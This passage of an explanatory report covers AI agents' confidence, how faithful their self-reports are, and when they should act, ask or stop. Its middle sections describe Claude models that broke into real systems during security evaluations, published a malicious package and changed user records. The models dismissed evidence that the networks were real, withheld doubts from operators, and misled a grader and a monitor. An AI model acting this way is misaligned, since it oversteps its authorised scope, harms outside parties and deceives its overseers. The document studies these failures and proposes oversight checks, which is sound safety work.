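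To test whether confidence was the cause, they changed it inside another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the model's activations on high-confidence questions and subtracted the average for low-confidence ones. While the model worked on new questions, they added this difference to its activations to raise confidence or subtracted it to lower confidence. The model declined to answer 66.5% of the questions at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence.

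However, they defined high confidence as a large difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining, so their edit may have changed the model's inclination to decline as well as its confidence in the answer.

They also asked each model, in a separate step, to rate an answer it had already given. These ratings were worse than the answer probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they still helped predict when each of the four models would decline to answer. So a model's stated confidence can reflect something that affects its behaviour even when that confidence is a poor guide to whether the model is right.

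#### Acting on doubt without noticing errors

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ*, asked four models of 7 to 15 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems and rate their confidence after every step. At the first wrong step, their average confidence that everything so far was correct was still 95% to 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.56, close to chance.

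Theron then cut the solutions off just after the first wrong step, replaced the model's confidence figure with 95% or 10%, and let it continue. Theron did the same after correct steps, to see how much harm misplaced doubt would cause. The table gives the share of continuations that ended with the right answer.

| Model | Wrong step, 95% inserted | Wrong step, 10% inserted | Correct step, 95% inserted | Correct step, 10% inserted |
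|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

All four models recovered from more errors when they read that they were unsure, but they also abandoned more correct work. Theron calculates how often an outside monitor would have to be right for inserted doubt to help overall:

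break-even precision = loss on correct steps / (gain on wrong steps + loss on correct steps)

For Llama this is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 0.56, so at least 56% of the steps the monitor flagged would have to be wrong.

#### How far the findings agree

Kumaran and colleagues' results and Theron's are compatible, because a signal can control behaviour without being accurate. In Gemma, activations just before the answer predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.59, yet changing confidence there strongly affected whether the model answered at all. GPT-4o's answer probabilities were much more accurate, at 0.90, so such signals are not always this weak.

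Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. Kumaran and colleagues asked for a rating after the model had answered, while Theron's models had to rate each step as they worked. Theron did not test whether the same models would detect their errors in a separate review, or whether their token probabilities dropped at the steps they got wrong. It is therefore unclear whether the models had any internal signal of uncertainty that their written ratings did not reflect.

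Okcu and colleagues, like Theron, found that inserted text can redirect a model. But their results on activations seem to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' results. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction did. Replacing all the activations in a window of up to 12 tokens worked in at most 21% of cases.

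One possible reason is that this window came at the end of the reasoning, when the model had usually settled on a choice and could still draw on everything it had written. Gemma answered without written reasoning, so there was no such text to counteract the edit. It may also be easier to change whether a model answers than which way it moves. These are guesses, since nobody has run all three sets of tests on one model, let alone on an agent diagnosing a fault.

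### How much weight to give a report

Written reasoning is some evidence of what drives an agent, even if it is incomplete, because editing it changes what models do. The activation-based tools in *Would this change your answer?* added nothing to what a predictor could learn from the transcript. The grid agent's answers about its surroundings rarely changed when its preferred move did, but they still helped Okcu and colleagues predict when it was about to abandon a good move.

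The argument for giving a report no weight without outside tests is that an unfaithful answer can look ordinary. A reader could not have inferred the reward or the rigged tool from the number 42 or the answer 491. The researchers knew what was missing because they had set up both situations, but a company investigating a real outage doesn't have that knowledge.

However, the strict view would leave most companies with nothing they could rely on. They can't read the activations of a closed model, and they won't resample an investigation ten times while 36 checkouts fail every minute. The strict view also applies the same standard to every claim in a report, although an engineer can check whether the connection limit changed without knowing the agent's reasons. Faithfulness matters more when approval depends on what the agent will do next, as with the agent that thinks it is working on a practice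 copy.

If an agent writes "I assumed this server was a test copy", that is a good reason to stop it, even if the sentence doesn't fully explain its behaviour. But the absence of such a sentence is only weak evidence that the agent didn't make that assumption. A sensible compromise is to run cue tests and resampling on a sample of past incidents whenever the company changes the model or the prompt. If these tests show that reports often leave out what changed the diagnosis, engineers should rely on the reports less during the next outage.

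### Training an agent to write approved-looking reports

Training could make reports less faithful, because the reward depends on what the reviewer can see. Suppose developers penalise the checkout agent whenever a reviewer finds an unchecked assumption in its report. The agent can avoid the penalty by checking more assumptions or by mentioning fewer, and mentioning fewer is less work. After enough training, reviewers may find fewer unchecked assumptions in the reports even though the agent investigates no better than before.

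Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training transcript in which something similar seems to have happened. The instructions prohibited macros, but Claude Mythos Preview used one and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. The NLA's text described the line as a way to mislead a grader, which the model's own writing never mentioned.

Rewarding a model for passing a fact check can also make its text less informative. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded their NLAs for claims that a judge could verify and penalised them for claims it could show to be false. The text became "vague and hedgy" when they did this throughout training. Doing it only for the last 50 rounds made the claims more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. These results are for NLA text, but an agent rewarded this way for its reports would have much the same incentive to be vague. It could write "a recent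 change may have affected payments", which is hard to mark as false but gives an engineer almost nothing to check.

Repeated rewriting can create the same pressure without any training. If an agent rewrites its report until a judge accepts it, as in Chang's method, the accepted version may be the one whose reasoning best fits a conclusion the agent never reconsidered. The company should keep the rejected drafts so a reviewer can see whether the agent changed its diagnosis or only its wording. Developers who want to reward reports directly should probably base the reward on something wording can't change, such as whether the stated cause proved right, and keep the cue tests and resampling out of training so the agent doesn't learn to pass them.

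## Four incidents in which Claude models misread their situation

Several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises, while writing in their chains of thought that those systems were simulated or belonged to the exercise. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic at first took these statements as evidence of what the models believed. It withdrew that conclusion about six weeks later, after testing the models in most of the ways described in the previous section.

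Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information, the flag, on another machine. Breaking into that machine is therefore the assigned task. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but didn't tell them which systems were in scope. The machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in released versions.

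The anomaly was evidence of a real network where the models expected none. Either the exercise included a simulated internet, or somebody had misconfigured the exercise and the network was real. Attacking the machines was the models' job if the network was simulated, but would harm strangers if it was real. To accept the misconfiguration hypothesis, a model also had to doubt its prompt.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

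| Model | How it explained what it found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | An elaborate simulated internet | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed |
| Internal research model | A sealed replica of the internet, with other competitors' targets on it | Broke into an outside system, then recognised a real company and stopped |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was part of the exercise | Copied and changed the company's user records |
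| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Machines that belonged to the exercise | Tried to abandon the task, then broke into an outside system |

Anthropic found three of the incidents by reviewing about 141,000 runs. It found the fourth, which involved Opus 4.6, among transcripts that this review had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

### How each model reached its explanation

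Mythos 5 reached the real internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. At action 81 it wrote that the site's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82 it wrote that publishing on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Anthropic reports that the model concluded this because it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for its secure connections, although they were genuine, and because it took the systems' 2026 date as a sign of staging.

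Mythos 5 never properly reconsidered whether it was in a simulation. When outside security scanners installed its package, it explained them as scripted actors. By then almost any observation could fit its hypothesis, because it took even a convincing website as evidence of an elaborate simulation, and a crude one would also have suggested a simulation.

The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, did test the idea. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model found the internet while searching for the target. It then used about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet was real. It had some strong evidence that it was, such as a security certificate that exactly matched the genuine one. But a well-known public storage site was missing, and some replies seemed to arrive too fast for a real network. The model decided that it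 was in a replica of the whole internet, and later assumed that neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets. Near the end it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

After about 1,800 actions without finding the flag, Opus 4.7 discovered a live website whose owner had nearly the same name as the fictional target. It wrote that this was a real website with real users, but assumed the site was in scope because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise. An engineer who checked only whether the model knew its target was real would have missed this mistaken assumption.

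The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's software made the command fail. Anthropic has not studied this incident in the same depth. In a preliminary reading, it found no reasoning passages in which the model called the environment simulated. The model treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of passages, and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unconnected with the exercise in only 1%. When researchers later asked the model what gave it the authority to enter the machines, it always cited the exercise.

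### Why Anthropic corrected its July account

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had "believed" the systems were part of the simulation, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also noted, cautiously, that only the newest of the three models then under review had stopped by itself, which was consistent with the hope that more advanced models respond better.

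Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, already suggested that the models might have interpreted evidence to preserve an initial belief. In the September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now saw two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could do harm.

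This mistake is easy to repeat. The Next Web's article about the September assessment, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, still said that "the model believed it". Mythos 5 did write hundreds of times that its surroundings were simulated, but whether that statement explains its actions is a causal question, which Anthropic needed resampling to investigate.

Language models did most of the grading in these experiments because there was too much output for people to read. Anthropic therefore trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage.

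### Mythos 5: the same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the outputs to be probably real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three of its actions, or about 1%. It treated the output as simulated in 72% of its actions and didn't address the question in the other 27%.

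These figures measure slightly different things. The fresh instances had to answer a question that the original model could skip. They also lacked the earlier context, including the prompt's statement that there was no internet, which any reasonable reader would have considered. But when the original model did take a position, it chose "simulated" about 98% of the time, so the cases where it took no position don't explain the gap.

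Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Around the time Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. By action 250 the figure was about 15%. After the first compaction, in which the software condenses a long record so that the model can continue, it fell to nearly zero, and it was still that low when the model published the package at about action 1,400. After a second compaction it rose to between 30% and 40%. The evidence for a real network had been growing all this time, yet the model had become less likely to acknowledge the possibility. The changes at the compactions suggest that its answers depended heavily on which parts of its history it could still see.

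Mythos 5 was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read (27% of answers) than when they asked an ordinary question (13%). It was slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action (13%) than after other actions (17%). Anthropic calls both effects small. The first is more troubling for anyone who relies on an agent's reports, because it suggests that the model withheld some doubts when it thought operators would read its answers.

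In one exchange, a researcher paused the run at action 81 and asked for the probability that the target was real. Mythos 5 answered 5%. The researcher asked why it was going ahead, since it had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target. Mythos 5 replied that 5% had been a "lazy hedge" and that the true figure was 1 to 2% or less, though it had seen no new evidence since its first answer. The models in Chang's study tended to give up correct answers under pressure, but Mythos 5 became more certain that the target wasn't real, which fit what it was already doing. When Anthropic put the same challenge to other answers that admitted some possibility of harm, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in 7%.

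#### Changing what the model saw

If Mythos 5 acted as it did because it believed the network was simulated, evidence that the network was real should have made it more careful. Anthropic edited the outputs just before two decisions to make the network look more real or more fake, then resampled five turns. When the model was about to commit to its plan, signs of a real network raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one run it wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

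The edits changed its later answers only slightly. When asked whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it said they would or might in 10% of unedited runs, 17% of runs with signs of a real network, and 3% of runs with signs of a fake one. The margins of error on the first two figures overlap.

When the researchers made a blunter edit, adding a line that said the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. So the model could respond to the facts, but only when they ruled out a simulation. "The target may be real" left a simulation possible, which seems to have been enough for the model to continue.

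Anthropic then tested whether Mythos 5 was carrying on mainly because it had already started. It inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the message came right before its next turn, the model stopped 90% of the time. With one turn of its own activity in between, it stopped 55% of the time, with two turns 45%, and with three 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic found the same pattern in the internal model and Opus 4.7, and suspects that this tendency to carry on also affected how Mythos 5 read new evidence.

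### The internal model: a real test with a biased reading

The internal model tried more honestly to find out where it was. During its long deliberation, it read 31% of its evidence as signs of a real network, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. A fresh instance that saw the same items one at a time read 66% of them as signs of a real network. In 75% of Anthropic's replays of the deliberation, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation, so the original run was not a fluke.

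Unlike Mythos 5, it admitted the bias when asked, at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them. In 28% of answers, it went on to conclude that the environment was real. One answer included the criticism that the model held evidence of a real network to a very high standard but accepted evidence of a fake one at face value.

The model's decision to stop was much less reassuring than it had seemed in July. When Anthropic resampled up to ten actions from the point where the model recognised a real company, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. It might still have stopped later, since a small chance of stopping adds up over many decisions, but only if those decisions were fairly independent of each other. Anthropic doesn't know whether they were.

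The researchers then wrote the beginning of the model's next passage of reasoning themselves:

| What they changed | Runs in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| Made the company look fictitious | 0% |
| Began the reasoning with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Began it with a statement that the environment was simulated | 0% |
| Began it with a statement that the environment was real | 100% |

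The model behaved in line with the belief that the researchers inserted. This would be expected if its own explanation steered its actions, but a model may also follow an inserted sentence when its actions did not depend on its own explanation. The contrast with Mythos 5 may also be smaller than it looks. Anthropic mostly gave Mythos 5 hints in the evidence, but put a flat statement in the internal model's reasoning. Mythos 5 also changed course when it read a flat statement.

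In a further experiment, Anthropic replaced the mixed evidence with unambiguous signs that the network was real. The model read them correctly and never attacked, but it didn't give up the task. It always began looking for another target that might be simulated, and a model that keeps looking may eventually mistake a real system for a simulated one.

Giving the model permission to stop had a large effect. Anthropic added an instruction that the model could use a command to end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason why a failure in the environment had made the task impossible. In runs from the point where the model found its target gone, it always abandoned the task within four turns. In runs from the later point where it deliberated about the internet, it did so within ten turns 40% of the time. Permission to stop apparently helps most before the agent has built an explanation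 that lets it continue.

### Opus 4.7: right about the target, wrong about permission

In follow-up questions, Opus 4.7 agreed 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter the company's system. When asked to divide its confidence among three explanations, it gave on average 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to the true explanation, a real company with no connection to the exercise. Yet it questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays.

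Anthropic changed the evidence about the company and the evidence about permission separately. The table gives the share of resampled runs in which the model interacted with the company's site.

| What the researchers added | Any interaction | Went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A domain record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
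| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference because the model already believed this, but signs that the model lacked permission made a large difference. Of the models studied in depth, Opus 4.7 gives the clearest case of a stated explanation that matches what drives the behaviour, although the explanation was wrong.

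Follow-up questions could expose the error. In one exchange, the model put the probability that it was authorised at 95%. The researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system. In every sample, the model answered that the authorisation did not and that it should have stopped. The question's wording was leading, so some of this agreement may be compliance, but the model had no grant of permission to point to.

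### What the activations suggest

Besides the experiments above, which use what the models wrote and did, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not expressed. The model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's text contained some indication that the environment was real, although the surrounding reasoning never raised that possibility. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the autoencoder's text described the page as real.

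Another tool, the T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Activations resembled the averages for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences.

Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own and says they only weakly suggest that Mythos 5's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That caution seems right, because autoencoders produce false details and the pages the model was reading were real, so the text may describe the pages rather than the model's assessment of them. It would help to know how often the same tool gives a "real" signal for convincing simulated pages.

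The autoencoders' text sometimes described the models as rationalising. A stable signal of rationalising appeared in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. The internal model had said in 225 of 300 answers that it wouldn't proceed against a target it knew to be real, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated. The signal appeared in ten of those 210 answers, and Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But as Anthropic points out for Mythos 5, a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe an answer that openly argues for continuing.

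Mythos 5's reasoning also persuaded an automated monitor that read it that nothing real was at stake.

### The innocent reading

On the most charitable view, the models drew a reasonable conclusion from false information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. Exercises like these commonly include realistic details, so, as Anthropic argued in July, a realistic-looking target would not by itself be clear evidence that the target was outside the simulation. Many of the models' training environments were also simulations, so a model in doubt had some reason to expect another one. In Opus 4.7's case, a real company also happened to have the same name as the fictional one.

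The strength of this defence depends on whether each new output is independent evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt and the usual design of exercises justify odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation. If each output is twice as likely on a real network as in a simulation, and the outputs are independent, seven of them bring the odds to 128 to 99 in favour of a real network. But the outputs aren't independent, because a well-made simulation would look realistic everywhere, so a hundred convincing web pages may be little better evidence than one. The fresh instances' 79% therefore doesn't prove that the original model should have reached the same verdict.

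This argument gives a model good reason to look for an observation that a simulation could hardly produce. The internal model looked for one, found the genuine certificate and explained it away. Mythos 5 ran no systematic test, in a run where it tried to obtain money to pay for a phone number, which is unusual in such an exercise.

The innocent reading explains well why the models started with the simulation hypothesis, but less well why Mythos 5 lowered its stated probability when challenged, or why it continued in the runs where it said the target might be real. A sincere belief also doesn't excuse recklessness, because a model that thinks there is a 5% chance it is attacking a stranger's system still has a reason to ask somebody first. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models pursued its own goal or tried to hide what it had done, and no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware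 of being misleading.

### Later models and later findings

Newer models did better when Anthropic placed them in the same records. When asked about bias just after the decisive step in Mythos 5's run, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 admitted it nearly every time, while Mythos 5 admitted it about 23% of the time. In most cases the newer models also backed off more often, but Opus 5 almost never backed off at the point where the internal model turned to its neighbours.

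Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside its stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. In every harmful run, the model had called something fake. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the infrastructure was real but thought the people or accounts it met were bots or actors. These rates are hard to interpret because the models were right to call things fake this time, and because an automated auditor was trying to provoke them.

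Anthropic found no single cause in training. Mythos 5 behaved worst in the replica of the incident, but it was not the most biased model on a separate test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10. It averaged about 4, while several older models scored between 4.5 and 6 and the two newest scored below 2. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 had excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated, which was true. Anthropic had also dropped from the final version some early training tasks that reward respect for boundaries, partly for fear that they made the model lazy. It now calls this a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on the biased-reasoning test.

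A separate incident involved the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI was slower to attribute a belief to the model. Its researchers said in August that they weren't yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

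AISI researchers then replicated the incident in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it targeted were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This is stronger evidence against the innocent reading than anything in Anthropic's experiments, because the model's own answer was that the harm would be real. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

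METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. This investigation is separate from METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on the risk report itself.

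Also in October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken further unintended actions during tests and internal use, including submitting real forms and working around websites' restrictions (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). In response, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Checks that the case supports

Suppose the online shop tells its agent that it is working on a practice copy of the customer database, but mistakenly connects the agent to the live one. Anthropic's experiments suggest several ways to notice that the agent has misread its situation.

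The shop can show the evidence to a fresh instance of the model, one item at a time. If the fresh instance classifies most of the records as probably live while the agent keeps labeling them test data, a person should investigate. The comparison would be fairer than Anthropic's if the fresh instance also saw the original instructions, so that it lacked only the agent's own reasoning. The check takes one short call per item, and a person needs to review an item only if the two classifications differ.

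Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm most often around the time it settled on its plan, and almost never when it carried the plan out. An engineer who asked only at the final step would have received a confident and misleading answer. The shop should therefore ask while the agent is still choosing a plan, save the answer, and show it beside the agent's later answer when the agent requests approval.

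The shop needs to ask the agent several questions, because the answers depend on the wording. It can ask whether the database is live, what the agent thinks it is connected to, and who gave it permission to change the records. If the answers contradict each other, they can't all be honest reports of what the agent believes. The question about permission is especially useful because it would have exposed Opus 4.7's mistake, which asking whether the situation was real would have missed. Telling an agent that its answer is private may draw out more doubts, but a company that then reads the answer is deceiving the agent, and later models may learn to expect such deception.

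The wording of the agent's instructions can help too. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the network turns out to be open. The old wording would then be false, which would give the agent a reason to think that whatever it can reach is simulated. The shop should likewise tell its agent not to change live records, instead of telling it that there are no live records. Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder only three turns old, so the shop should repeat the instruction just before any risky step.

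Finally, the agent needs a way to give up that doesn't count as failure. When the internal model had this option at the time its target disappeared, it always took it. The early version of Opus 4.6 had a command for giving up and tried eight times to abandon its task, but the command did not work.

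## Deciding whether to act, ask or stop

The checkout agent estimated a 0.76 probability that the new deployment was causing the failures. More investigation might have made it more confident, but about 36 checkouts were failing every minute. Whether 0.76 was high enough to act on depends on which repair the agent was considering.

### The threshold for acting

Let G be the gain from acting on a right diagnosis instead of waiting, and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. If the diagnosis has a probability p of being right, acting is worth

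pG − (1 − p)L

on average, and waiting is worth 0. Acting is therefore better when p is greater than L / (G + L).

Suppose the agent proposes to put the old version back on the two updated servers. If the release caused the errors, the rollback stops them, a gain of 10 in some convenient unit. If it didn't, the engineers lose some time and have to deploy the new version again, a loss of 5. The threshold for acting is therefore a probability of 5 / 15 = 0.33 that the release is the cause. The agent's probability is 0.76, well above the threshold, and the expected gain from the rollback is 7.6 − 1.2 = 6.4.

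Now suppose the release also changed the database layout, so that undoing it means restoring the database from a backup made before the release. The shop would lose every order placed since then. If the diagnosis is wrong, it loses those orders and checkout still fails, so L is 200. With G still at 10, the threshold is 200 / 210 = 0.95, and at 0.76 the restore is worth 7.6 − 48 = −40.4. Even the 0.90 that the agent reached after finding the settings file would not be enough. (A gain of 10 is generous, because the shop loses the orders even if the diagnosis is right. A smaller gain would raise the threshold further.)

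So the same diagnosis justifies the rollback but not the restore. If the shop set a single threshold of 0.8 for every repair, it would block the rollback at 0.76, which is worth doing, and allow the restore at 0.90, which isn't.

L depends heavily on whether the action is reversible. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design for approval gates based on reversibility and potential damage. Rules block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones, and send everything else to a person. This is a reasonable approximation, but it ignores the agent's confidence, so it could allow a rollback that the agent thinks has a 20% chance of helping.

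The threshold also assumes that p is calibrated. This hardly matters for the rollback, since even a p of 0.6 would exceed the threshold of 0.33. For the restore, overconfidence of a few points could change the decision, and few companies will have enough data to detect it. If 95 of 100 diagnoses stated at 0.95 turn out to be right, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.89 to 0.98.

### What a human check is worth

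Suppose a human check causes a loss of 1, mostly from delay, and the reviewer catches a share q of wrong diagnoses and never rejects a right one. Checking before the rollback prevents an average loss of (1 − p) × q × L = 0.24 × q × 5 = 1.2q, so it is worthwhile only if q is above 0.83. If the agent is overconfident and its true accuracy is 0.6, more of its diagnoses are wrong, and the check is worthwhile if q is above 0.5.

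The calculation for the restore is different, because without a check the agent shouldn't do it at all. With a check, the restore is worth

7.6 − 48 × (1 − q) − 1,

which is positive only if q is above 0.86. If the true accuracy is 0.6, q has to be above 0.94.

Few reviewers are likely to be that good. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment resolved 39% of the errors that automatic checks had missed, and participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions they saw in permission prompts. Diagnoses may be easier or harder to judge, but if the shop's reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, an approval raises the probability that the diagnosis is right only from 0.76 to 0.86. Restoring the database under this approval policy is worth −17.4 on average, so the shop would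 do better to forbid the restore than to let this reviewer approve it.

The table compares a hurried reviewer who glances at the report (cost 0.2, catching 30% of wrong diagnoses) with one who follows the evidence (cost 3, catching 95%). The numbers are invented, and p is 0.76.

| Policy | Value of the rollback | Value of the restore |
|---|---|---|
| Act without a check | 6.4 | −40.4 |
| Glance, then act if approved | 6.6 | −26.2 |
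| Careful check, then act if approved | 4.5 | 2.2 |

A glance is enough for the rollback, because a careful check isn't worth the time it takes. The restore, which nobody can undo, is worth considering only after a careful check. An engineer with ten minutes and several requests waiting should therefore spend nearly all of that time on the restore.

These figures overstate the benefit of review because they assume the reviewer never rejects a correct diagnosis, which people sometimes do. If the reviewer rejected one correct diagnosis in ten, the shop would lose another 0.76 on average. Checking the rollback would then not be worth its cost of 1, even if the reviewer caught every mistake.

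### Gathering more evidence

The agent can also make another observation before deciding. To calculate the value of that observation, it subtracts the value of its best decision now from the expected value of its best decision after observing.

Suppose one more query on the payment traces would come back positive 95% of the time if the release caused the anomaly and 10% of the time if it didn't. A positive result would raise the agent's confidence from 0.76 to 0.97, and a negative one would lower it to 0.15. The agent would go ahead only after a positive result.

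- For the rollback, this plan is worth 0.76 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.24 × 0.10 × 5 = 7.1. Acting now is worth 6.4, so the query is worth 0.7.
- For the restore, the plan is worth 7.2 − 4.8 = 2.4. The best decision now is to wait, which is worth 0, so the query is worth 2.4.

If each minute of delay adds a loss of 0.2, the agent should wait up to three and a half minutes for the result before a rollback, and up to about twelve minutes before a restore.

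An agent should not wait for an observation that can't change its decision, however informative it is. For example, if a negative result would lower the agent's confidence only to 0.5, the agent would roll back anyway. De Kleer and Williams's entropy calculation would still favour that observation, because it measures only how much the agent learns about the cause.

Sometimes the agent already has the evidence it needs but has to arrange it differently. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) distinguishes between acquiring missing evidence, transforming evidence the agent already has, and probing a system to see how it responds. Lining up the release log with the payment log by time is a transformation. It takes seconds and doesn't touch the live system, so an agent should usually try something like it before running new tests or waking an engineer.

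### Asking a person

Some facts, such as whether a colleague lowered the connection limit on purpose, are not in any log, so the agent can learn them only by asking someone. To decide whether to ask, it makes the same calculation as for a query, but weighs the interruption to that person instead of the resources a query would use.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models do this calculation themselves. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, generates possible answers to each candidate question, and estimates how much each answer would improve its final choice. It asks the best question if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The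 alternatives included asking until confidence passed a fixed threshold, which ignores how much is at stake.

The calculation still relies on the agent's own probabilities. An agent that is too sure of its diagnosis expects the answer to confirm it, so it undervalues the question and asks too rarely. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a benchmark that doesn't depend on the agent's opinion. A person knows facts that the agent's records lack, and an optimisation program calculates, for each fact, how much worse the agent's plan could be if that fact stays unknown. The benchmark can measure whether agents ask about the facts that matter.

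Matsnev's separate figure for uncertainty about the request helps an agent decide whether to ask a person or keep working. The checkout agent may find the cause by reading more logs, but it won't learn from them whether the shop would rather lose some orders or stay down for another hour. The agent gives this figure before it chooses an action, and must ask if the figure is 0.5 or more, where 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference.

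How well this works depends on the model. On shopping tasks with details removed, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 83% of the incomplete requests and GPT-5.1 on only 11%. The extra instructions also lowered success on the tasks. Averaged over five models and five sets of tasks, it fell from 28.6% with a single confidence figure to 27.0% with the method. In some of the failures, the agent spent most of its reasoning debating whether the request was complete and then hardly considered what to do. The drop was much larger for GPT-5.1 on a set of realistic website tasks, where success fell from 32% to 19%.

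One person may also have too little time to answer every question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies policies for deciding when to search, work or ask on each of several tasks, and which question the person answers, including when the person is available only a quarter of the time. An on-call engineer at night is in roughly that position. The agent needs a default for when nobody answers, and for an action like the restore, that default should be to do nothing. The agent should also stop when its confidence is below the threshold and no available check or question is worthwhile. It should then post what it has found, including the causes it could not rule out, and hand the problem over. This works better if the agent has explicit permission to abandon the task.

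### Scoring confidence by the decisions it leads to

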